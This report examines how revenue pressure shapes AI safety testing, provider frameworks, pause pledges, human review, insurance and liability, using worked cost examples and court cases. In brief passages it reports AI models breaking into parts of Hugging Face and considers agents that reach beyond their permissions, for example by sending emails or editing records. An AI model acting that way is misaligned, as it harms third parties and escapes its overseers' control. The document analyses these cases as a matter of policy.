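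The companies described some of these ties in their answers to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI listed only three of its testers as having no financial ties to it: the American and British government AI institutes, and METR, a research nonprofit. OpenAI gives testers free use of its models as needed but does not regard this as a financial incentive. Google pays its testers and says the payments never depend on their conclusions.

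Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish anything from pre-release testing, and OpenAI has the final say over the report it issues with each model. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous. Review also need not distort the findings. METR published its own results and said that OpenAI's review had not changed their conclusions or tone.

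Outside testers mostly run additional tests. The institute also looked for reviews in which independent experts checked a company's own danger tests, including whether staff had run them properly and interpreted them fairly. In evidence up to 3 June 2026, it found no mention of such a review for the flagship models of any of the nine companies.

Government testers don't need a provider's money, but they can come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the American government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were informally reporting to a White House office.

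Customers can test a product more independently than its seller can, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis tool. But a bank that tests a general-purpose model on its own loans learns only how the model performs for that use.

### The auditors due by 31 December

On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had each agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year "to monitor model safety". Each will also form an internal team for the same purpose and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. Each company also aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance by that date.

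The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the purpose of the controls as ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That could cover an agent that opened bank records it had no reason to use, but it would not cover one that stayed within its permissions and misjudged the plumber's risk of default.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Illinois has more detailed rules in SB 315, which the Future of Life Institute summarises.

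| | White House commitments | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary | Legal duty for large developers |
| Timing | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 | An audit every year, starting in 2028 |
| Subject | Model safety | Compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks |
| Auditor's independence | No terms in the list of commitments | No financial interest in each other; pay cannot depend on the result |
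| Access | No terms in the list | All necessary materials, including unredacted versions of published documents |
| Publication | No terms in the list | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |

Under the Illinois rules, the developer still hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to keep the work has a reason to avoid offending the developer. The ban on tying pay to the result removes only the most direct form of that pressure. For the six companies, the auditors' independence will depend largely on whether their contracts let them choose their own tests, see unfavourable results and publish their findings without the company's approval.

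## How revenue pressure affects limits on use and human review

When testers find a danger, a provider can delay the model, restrict who may use it or add filters, each of which can reduce sales. A deployer can have a person check the model's outputs, which takes staff time on every case. These measures keep costing money long after testing ends.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a provider's written policy on which dangers to test for and which safeguards to add when a model proves dangerous. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two thresholds, "High" for models that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous and "Critical" for models that could open new routes.

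OpenAI staff begin with automated tests, with warning levels set in advance. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out the most a determined criminal could get out of it. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own safety leaders, which judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold. Before release, a model at High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model at Critical needs them during development too, because it could do damage or be stolen before any customer has used it. The committee then reviews a report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leaders, who have the final decision.

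The thresholds can affect a product without conclusive proof that it is dangerous. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 when it knew only that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

But "sufficiently" leaves a lot to judgment. A blog post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, argues that the policy is too vague about the required level of assurance to be much of a commitment. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the title of their paper, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. Since the people with the final say are also responsible for the company's revenue, the Future of Life Institute recommends ending their power to override the committee.

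The framework also covers only the most severe harms. OpenAI removed persuasion from it in April 2025 and now handles persuasion through other rules. A chatbot that talked most of its customers into buying sponsored products would not reach any of the framework's thresholds, and neither would one that misjudged borrowers.

### What happens when a rival is less careful

Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and without comparable safeguards. The reasoning is that criminals could use the other model instead, so OpenAI's safeguards would prevent less harm. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the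 other developer. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) summarizes these conditions.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. One problem is that the least careful company can set the standard for everyone. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI works at 8. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model at 2, OpenAI could drop to 3, provided it judged the added risk to be small. A third company could then make the same argument, citing two weakly protected models. Even if the first rival later fixed its model, the other two weakly protected models would still be on the market.

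According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic promised in early versions of its policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic dropped that promise in the rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. The new version separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

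Anthropic explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

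The policy replaces the old promise with commitments that depend on competitors. The main ones apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

| Situation | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The company is clearly ahead | Usual safeguards required | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
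| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Usual safeguards required | Match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | May lower requirements, but must stay above that rival | No commitment to delay |

Commercial pressure is greatest in the last row, because a delay would send customers to a less careful competitor. OpenAI keeps a minimum standard there but can change it. Anthropic keeps its own plans, some of which are firm. For example, it will maintain its filters and access controls on models that could help people with basic scientific training make chemical or biological weapons. But it doesn't promise to hold back a highly capable model.

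We can't tell from either text how much revenue influenced the policy. Anthropic's argument is about the total risk to society, and would be reasonable even for a company with no shareholders. But it also permits what a company worried about sales would want to do. Anthropic admits elsewhere in the policy that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

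Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. The July version, which was in force at the start of December, still has an appendix on competitors.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on the models it expected to build, not on those it had. Its promise to delay when ahead also requires clear evidence that no competitor is close, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that America's leading AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So the promise probably doesn't bind Anthropic now.

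### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index compares these policies with the companies' other safety practices. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, using public documents and a questionnaire that five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then chose their own weights and graded each company in six areas against absolute standards, and the institute averaged their grades.

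| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Reviewers wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, partly because the policy is fairly detailed and provides for outside audits.

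The grades are informed opinions, and another panel might weigh the same evidence differently. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. One of the seven experts runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Reviewers can also give more credit to a company that publishes more. The indicators concentrate on dangerous capabilities, governance and transparency, so a bank could use the index to judge how seriously a provider takes catastrophic risk, but it would learn little about the provider's loan recommendations.

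### Pledges to slow down

By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they could support slowing or pausing development. The Future of Life Institute noted that each wanted companies in several countries to stop together, on terms that could be verified, and that none had committed to stop first.

That changed somewhat in the autumn, after OpenAI's short pause in August. In September, Amodei called for slower development and offered outside evaluators access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, which delayed some launches.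 More than 100 employees are moving from building models to safety and security, joining dozens who moved earlier.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. Amodei wants the law to make all developers wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The difference fits the company's view that one developer can't slow down very much on its own. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

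Assuming, as before, that a new model raises Anthropic's revenue by 5%, it brings in about $65 million a week. If the release slips by the same six weeks as the training, the company loses roughly $390 million in sales.

Less is known about how customers reacted. Hornstein, in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers*, reports that the pledges worried some startups that buy from the two providers. A startup that has promised investors a product based on next spring's model has good reason to worry. But the providers may not lose revenue, because startups have few alternatives if both leading suppliers slow down at once. A bank might even welcome a slower pace, because the model it validated would stay current for longer.

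Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay, although investors had worried in October that its growth would slow (Hof, 2026, *AI safety and financing worries multiply but everyone's still racing*). Investors may have seen the delay as prudent, or as too short to matter. The rise could also have been a response to rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan says circulated the weekend before and which Anthropic had not confirmed.

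Some critics think the pledges come too late. Several safety researchers have broken with Anthropic in recent months, and some argue that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. Shortly before the share sale, a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. The company plans to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

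### Limits that cost money

*I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amodei's list of nine decisions that he says made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. The best documented concerns Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. Anthropic had it in February 2026 but let only a small group of cyber defence partners use it until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Amodei wrote that this probably sacrificed "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders some months to repair their systems, but it couldn't stop others from developing similar abilities for long.

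Anthropic also turned away firms under Chinese control, and its biology filters are strict enough that rivals use them as a selling point against it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can raise standards as well as lower them. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

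This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has an interest in looking principled, but anyone can check the dates of the Mythos release. The examples show that a provider under heavy pressure to sell can keep an expensive limit, but not how often Anthropic gave in to that pressure, because nobody publishes the limits a company considered and rejected.

### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans may turn out to be the most costly limit on use. The government would not accept any restrictions, so Anthropic gave up the contract and is now fighting its designation as a supply-chain risk.

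In court, the government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The worry is understandable, since an army would not want a supplier that could change how its equipment behaves during an operation. Part of Anthropic's case is a free speech claim, in effect that the government punished it for stating what its product should not do.

The courts have disagreed. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, and the majority accepted the security argument. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling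 still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

If the ruling survives, other providers will know that they can lose more business than the contract itself by refusing a government's terms. That would make similar limits more expensive to keep, whatever their merits.

Even a limit that survives revenue pressure may do less than it appears to. The Future of Life Institute recounts that journalists pressed Amodei on Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. A provider that relies on a human decision-maker usually can't tell how carefully that person checked the system's output.

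### What human review costs

Banks and insurers face a milder version of the same problem. Suppose an insurer decides 10,000 claims a year and each takes an employee 20 minutes, for a total of 3,333 hours. If an AI system recommends each decision and an employee spends eight minutes reviewing it, the total falls by 2,000 hours to 1,333. The insurer can save those remaining hours too by dropping the review.

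Now suppose the system gets 2% of the claims wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those errors.

| | Staff hours | Errors made by the AI | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with an eight-minute review | 1,333 | 200 | 80 |
| AI without review | 0 | 200 | 200 |

Dropping the review lets 120 more errors through. Whether that makes financial sense depends on the cost of catching each one. If *w* is the hourly wage, *t* the hours per review, *e* the system's error rate and *c* the share of errors that reviewers catch, the cost per error caught is

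*wt*/(*ec*).

At $40 an hour, this costs about $444. If the same figures applied to its loans, the plumber's bank would pay that, since a default costs it $9,000 and a wrongful refusal costs it $1,000. A shop would not pay that much to stop its chatbot from wrongly granting a $50 refund.

If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, reviewers catch only 12 errors in 10,000 cases, and each costs about $4,444 to find. Review still pays for itself when it prevents a default, but not when it prevents a wrongful refusal. The more accurate system makes fewer such mistakes, but it also removes the bank's financial reason to look for them. An honest plumber who is refused still loses just as much as before.

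A deployer can also keep human review but give reviewers less time. Suppose reviewers spend two minutes on each case instead of eight and catch 20% of the errors instead of 60%. At the original error rate, the cost per error caught falls to about $333, so the faster review looks like better value, even though it misses 160 errors instead of 80. The deployer could still say that a person checks every case, as the providers' usage policies require.

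Reviewing only some cases is a more defensible way to save time. If 3,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are refusals, checking only those takes 400 hours. This will catch most of the errors only if most of them are among the refusals, so the organisation also has to check a sample of approvals to see whether that is true.

### How many errors reviewers catch

The 60% in this example is assumed, and the true figure could be much higher or lower. The earlier experiments with sponsored e-books and AI tools that express doubt suggest that readers can miss problems and that presentation matters. But the participants were not trained reviewers looking for mistakes, so the results don't show what share of errors a loan officer would find.

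An organisation can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by adding files with known errors to their work. If they catch 30 of 50, the best estimate is 60%, though the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. The planted errors need to resemble the system's real ones, so a refusal based on a misread income figure is a fairer test than one with an obvious contradiction on the first page.

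Employees working without the system also make mistakes, and the example does not include their error rate. If they would get 5% of claims wrong, even the unreviewed system would be an improvement on average. The organisation would still want to know whether the system's errors affected different people from those affected by employees' errors.

### Whether businesses are dropping review

A survey by the news site VentureBeat suggests that businesses grew more cautious in the summer of 2026 (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In July, 75% of respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents said they either let agents make some changes to live software based on automated tests alone or were working towards it within a year. By August, that share had fallen to 56%, while the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable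 future had risen from 20% to 42%.

Experience with AI failures may have contributed to the change in opinions. Among respondents whose organisations test AI before deployment, 61% had seen at least one agent or language-model feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. But the survey did not establish the cause of the change, and it took place before Amodei's September essay.

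The size of the drop is doubtful. VentureBeat surveyed separate groups of volunteers from its readers and panel members, and the August group had 140 respondents. More of the August group made final purchasing decisions, but the share fell among those decision-makers too, from 88% to 61%. Reported use of OpenAI's own testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Businesses rarely adopt software that fast, so the two groups probably differed in other ways.

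The question was also about changes to software, which engineers can often reverse. A business that requires approval for those changes might still let an agent refuse refunds without it, or the other way round. The survey is at least evidence that commercial pressure doesn't push every buyer towards less review. In August, slightly more respondents named human review than any other area as the one where their reliability spending would grow most.

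### Unreviewed errors in predictive products

For decades, lenders have used credit scores without reviewing each case. This is tolerable partly because the software can do so little. A wrong score can lead to a bad loan or a wrongful refusal, but a credit model can't send emails, change an income figure or promise an interest rate the bank doesn't offer. An AI agent with access to the bank's records and email can do all of these, and a reviewer who checks only its final recommendation may never see these actions.

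An error can reach many people even when a model's output is fixed. If a data supplier starts recording a paid-off loan as unpaid, the model will mark down every applicant with such a loan, and an automatic cut-off will refuse many of them before anyone notices. The false accusations of welfare fraud against Dutch parents show how far harm can spread when people have no effective way to object.

Errors of this kind are at least uniform, so once the bank finds the bad field, it can rerun the scores and identify everyone it wrongly refused. With a language model, a phrase in a letter may cause one applicant's refusal and something else may cause the next, so finding one mistake may not help the bank find the others.

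A deployer can give an agent some of the credit model's restrictions. For example, the bank could let the agent read the plumber's file and return a probability and a draft letter, but not send anything or edit records. These limits take no reviewer time and hold even when reviewers are in a hurry. They also reduce the savings the bank bought the agent for, since an employee still has to send the letter.

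## When buyers, courts and insurers make safety profitable

A bank that stops its agent from sending letters gives up some savings to avoid a possible loss. This makes much more business sense if the bank, rather than somebody else, would bear that loss. Likewise, a provider's tests and filters make business sense when the provider would bear the cost of the failures they could prevent.

If a bank uses a model to choose borrowers and they don't repay, the bank loses the money. The model's provider loses nothing at first, but the bank may demand a lower price, switch to a rival provider or sue. If either company is insured, its insurer may raise the premium.

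### How the cost of a failure escapes

AI sometimes harms people who didn't buy it. When OpenAI's models broke into parts of Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible, according to Reuters reports cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Neither the victim of a break-in nor the plumber, who didn't choose the bank's software, can respond as a dissatisfied customer would, by no longer buying the product.

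Buyers may also be unable to tell how good a product is. Suppose a bank processes 10,000 applications a year and can choose between two models, one that wrongly approves 1% of applicants and one that wrongly approves 2%. The better model avoids 100 defaults, worth $900,000, so the bank should be willing to pay up to $90 more per application for it, compared with a token bill of 4.5 cents. But a bank that can't tell the two apart won't pay extra for either, so the careful seller earns nothing for its additional work. That seller could show its confidence by offering to cover part of the loss from each default, but standard contracts mostly leave such losses with the buyer.

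The third problem is that a company can cause more damage than it can pay for. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". Suppose a small AI company with $2 million in assets runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 million of damage. A $30,000 safeguard would halve the risk. It would prevent $50,000 of expected damage, so it is worth buying. But the company can lose only its $2 million, so the safeguard is worth just $10,000 to its owners, and they will skip it. Bankruptcy is a real possibility in this industry. In October, *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) listed a bankruptcy filing by the chatbot company Character.AI among the week's news.

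### A model of who pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out what profit-seeking companies would do when one provider sells a language model to several competing deployers. The companies move in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each deployer bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each deployer decides how much to invest in safety itself.
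4. The deployers compete for customers by choosing how much to produce.

When an accident happens, only the deployers lose reputation or pay fines. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider suffers no direct loss, but it can charge more for a safer model because that model saves the agencies money.

A deployer's cost of producing one unit is

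*a* + *b*/*N*^*β*,

where *N* is the amount of effective safety data, meaning examples used to train the model to avoid mistakes. The cost with perfect training is *a*, the extra cost of imperfect training is governed by *b*, and *β* sets how quickly more data helps. With *a* = 0.2, *b* = 0.4 and *β* = 0.5, raising *N* from 100 to 400 cuts the unit cost from 0.24 to 0.22. The next cut of 0.01 takes another 1,200 examples.

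The provider's data is less relevant to each deployer than the deployer's own. Tsoy writes *N* = *k* + *n*^*ρ*, where *k* is the deployer's data, *n* is the provider's and *ρ* is between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's examples are worth only 100 of a travel agency's. But the provider's work helps every agency at once, unlike an agency's own work.

### Why deployers may invest more than the provider

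An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs, so it can win customers from other agencies. The sales it gains are mostly sales that other agencies lose, so competing deployers tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. If there are five deployers with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), *β* is still 0.5 and the provider does little, Tsoy's formulas imply that the deployers will reach about 76% more effective safety data than the amount that maximises the industry's profit.

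That is excessive only from the shareholders' point of view. In the same example, the deployers still fall slightly short of the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' benefit, and that total excludes direct harm to consumers from accidents. Stronger competition doesn't always help, because it can reduce the profits that make safety worth buying.

The provider has the opposite problem. Suppose some safety work would cost it 6 and save the deployers 10 in total, but it can recover only 5 through higher fees. The work would create a net gain of 4, but the provider would lose 1, so it doesn't do it. If the deployers agreed to pay the provider 7, it would gain 1 and they would gain 3. But in Tsoy's model, bargaining starts after the provider has spent the money, and each deployer negotiates separately. If ten deployers would each save 1, each would rather let the other nine pay.

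A provider's incentive to invest in safety also depends on how it charges deployers. A fee per token raises a deployer's cost on every sale, so the deployer loses customers as well as paying the fee. With the five deployers above, each dollar the provider collects this way costs a deployer about $1.17, so the provider can recover less of the value of its safety work. Tsoy finds that providers invest more under subscriptions. Anthropic mostly charges by usage, which gives it the weaker incentive.

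Tsoy's model describes frequent, fairly small errors that become rarer as training data accumulates, so it excludes catastrophic risks such as a cyberattack on a power grid. It also assumes that the AI gives deployers only a modest cost advantage, so no company drives its rivals out of business. Nobody has fitted the formulas to real companies' accounts, so the model shows how incentives could work but not how strong they are.

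### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

If the provider invests too little, a government might require deployers to reach a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that such a rule can make products less safe. In the simplest version of its model, a provider brings a product to safety level *x* at a cost of *x*². The deployer, a specialist such as a company that builds lending software, then raises it to *y* at a cost of (*y* − *x*)². Buyers pay for safety, so the product earns *y*, and the two companies divide the revenue in shares agreed beforehand.

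With an equal split and no rule, each company contributes 0.25 and the product reaches 0.5. If the provider did nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25, and the provider's revenue would fall. A legal minimum for the specialist removes this risk, because the provider can do nothing and rely on the specialist to meet the minimum alone.

| Legal minimum | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
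|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.38 for the specialist | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| 0.49 for the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the provider, 1 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Laufer and colleagues use the minimum of 0.49 as an example. The 0.38 row, calculated from the same formulas, shows that a weaker rule can do more damage. When the law binds both companies, as in the last row, safety doubles and both earn more because each can count on the other to do its share. Companies that ask for regulation may therefore sincerely want it.

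Tsoy's model has no such backfiring, which Tsoy attributes to Laufer's cost formula and simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. In Laufer's model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to the provider's safety work, so the final level of safety falls when the provider does less. In Tsoy's, deployers keep adding data until they reach a target, so they make up for anything the provider leaves undone. A legal minimum raises safety if it is above that target and otherwise changes nothing. Laufer's provider has also already secured its share of the revenue when it cuts its effort, whereas Tsoy's would still have to negotiate its fee with customers who can see that it has done less.

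Real contracts have some of both features. A small lender pays a published price per token, while a large bank can renegotiate when a new model comes out. In lending, the EU's AI Act comes close to regulating only the specialist, so Laufer's warning would apply if the Act's accuracy standard proved weak.

### Whether business buyers pay for reliability

Both models assume that safety eventually brings in money. There is little public evidence that business buyers pay more for a safer model or leave a provider after an accident. Epic's withdrawal of its one-size-fits-all sepsis tool suggests that published failures can hurt a seller, though only after several years of sales.

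The businesses in the VentureBeat survey that planned to spend more on human review were willing to pay for reliability, but that money goes to their own staff and doesn't reward the provider for making a better model. Spellbook moved its spending after Anthropic became a competitor, not after an accident. Anthropic's strict biology filters seem to deter some buyers.

After an accident, a buyer may turn first to its lawyers. The technology chief of a large hedge fund told VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, that if an AI agent breached the firm's systems, the first call would be to its general counsel. One person's plan is weak evidence, but it fits a market where switching providers does not recover money already lost.

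Sales records could largely settle whether customers punish AI companies for accidents. If they do, businesses that used OpenAI's models should have moved work to other providers at a higher rate after the July break-ins than before. The comparison would have to account for price cuts and new models in the same months.

### What insurers can do

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when this incentive reduces harm overall. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but it did not fund the research.

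Insurance can also make harm more likely, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to avoid them, a problem economists call moral hazard. As the example of the $30,000 safeguard shows, this risk depends heavily on whether the insurer can see what its customer does.

| Company's situation | What it saves by halving the risk | Buys the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, can pay the full $10 million | $50,000 | Yes |
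| Uninsured, has only $2 million | $10,000 | No |
| Fully insured, premium ignores the safeguard | $0 | No |
| Fully insured, premium reflects the safeguard | $50,000 | Yes |

Insurers can also make the customer pay part of each loss, though here the customer would have to bear at least 60% before the safeguard was worth buying. They can inspect the customer's operations, refuse cover unless it follows certain practices, or reject a claim when it has broken the policy's terms. Some insurers have paid for safety research or lobbied for stricter laws. But others have underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information.

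The company with $2 million probably wouldn't buy insurance voluntarily, because full cover would cost about $100,000 a year before the insurer's expenses, while the owners' expected loss is only $20,000. A law could require the company to buy cover, and the premium would reflect damage the owners could otherwise ignore.

Trout expects insurance to help least with small risks and with accidents involving a company's own product, where market forces already supplement the threat of a lawsuit. Many bad loan recommendations fit that description. Insurance could do more against catastrophes that hit outsiders, because AI companies are racing for market share, each gets only part of the benefit of its safety research, and their founders tend to be overconfident. One disaster could also ruin the reputation of the whole industry, including companies that had been careful.

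But insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks. Trout therefore proposes that the law require a few leading developers to carry insurance for catastrophes only. Ideally, a single specialised insurer owned by its policyholders would provide the cover. The law would bar a developer from using an insurer it alone owns, since that insurer would have little reason to be strict. The hardest part would be setting the premium, because the insurer would have almost no past AI catastrophes to learn from, whereas car insurers have millions of past accidents. It would have to rely on expert judgment and tests of the models.

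### The Workday case

Courts can make a seller bear costs that its contract assigns to the customer, because the person suing never signed that contract. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicant Derek Mobley is suing a company whose software helps employers screen candidates. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024) summarises his claim as discrimination based on race, age and disability.

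The main question was whether Mobley could sue the seller, when it was the employers who had rejected him. According to the law firm Proskauer, the court dismissed the first version of the case in January 2024 because it found too little to show that Workday was an employment agency. Mobley then argued that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in July the court let that claim go ahead. American discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* quotes the court's reasoning that an employer cannot "escape liability for discrimination by delegating" work such as hiring to another company.

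According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, the court asked before ruling whether anyone would be liable if a seller knew that its software rejected everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers using it didn't know. If only employers could be liable, the seller might escape liability even though it is the only company able to fix the software.

In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed older applicants to pursue the age claim against Workday together, and more than 15,000 have joined. A judge has also let claims under California law proceed because the company is headquartered in the state (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

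On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to stop applicants from suing as a group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that employers make the decisions, and that each one chooses whether to enable the disputed features and how to configure them. It also says there is no evidence that the software scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

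That comparison weakens the applicants' case but doesn't settle it. Most job applications end in rejection or silence, so a list of bad outcomes could look the same with or without a biased tool. A better test would compare how often similar older and younger applicants reached an interview, but Workday says the data obtained for the case doesn't include ages. The court will hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. It has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

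A lender must explain why it refused a loan, even if another company built the model, whereas the seller of a medical tool may itself have to satisfy the FDA before any patient is hurt. In hiring, an applicant could bring a claim directly against the software company because the law also covers an employer's "agent".

Plaintiffs would find it harder to hold the provider of a general-purpose model liable on the same grounds. Workday sells features made for screening applicants. If an employer writes its own system prompt telling a general-purpose model to rank CVs, the provider can argue that it took on no part of the hiring and didn't know about it. Advertising the model for recruitment would weaken that argument.

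### Warnings as evidence

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for false statements in its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected Google's defence that users could check the answers themselves, and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". The case concerned published statements, so it doesn't establish who pays when a bank follows a bad recommendation. But it suggests that telling people to check an AI's output won't always protect the AI's provider from liability.

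VandeHei and Allen report that American courts are treating chatbots as products rather than speech. Makers of products can owe damages for dangers they could have foreseen, and can also owe punitive damages if they knew of a danger and sold the product anyway. AI companies have publicly described the dangers of their technology for years, and a victim's lawyer could read those warnings to a jury. VandeHei and Allen expect company lawyers to push for less candour, which would leave buyers and regulators less informed. The companies could argue that their warnings show they took the risks seriously.

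### The case for strict liability

In many lawsuits over accidents, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was. Kahn gives the example of a tiger's owner, who in many places must compensate anyone the animal injures.

Suppose an AI agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $100 million of damage to outsiders, and reasonable care would cut that to 1%. Under a negligence rule, a careful provider owes nothing, and outsiders bear the remaining expected loss of $1 million a year. Under strict liability, the provider bears that loss, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would think to require, and to not run the agent if it brings in less than $1 million a year.

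Porcaro would treat advanced AI as an "ultrahazardous" activity, an existing category in American law, because nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) similarly argues that the companies pursuing vast revenues, rather than society, should carry the risk. Trout adds that insurance works best alongside strict liability, which doesn't depend on fault. Strict liability might also penalise companies less for being candid about risks, since they would owe compensation whether or not they had foreseen the danger, though punitive damages could still depend on what they knew.

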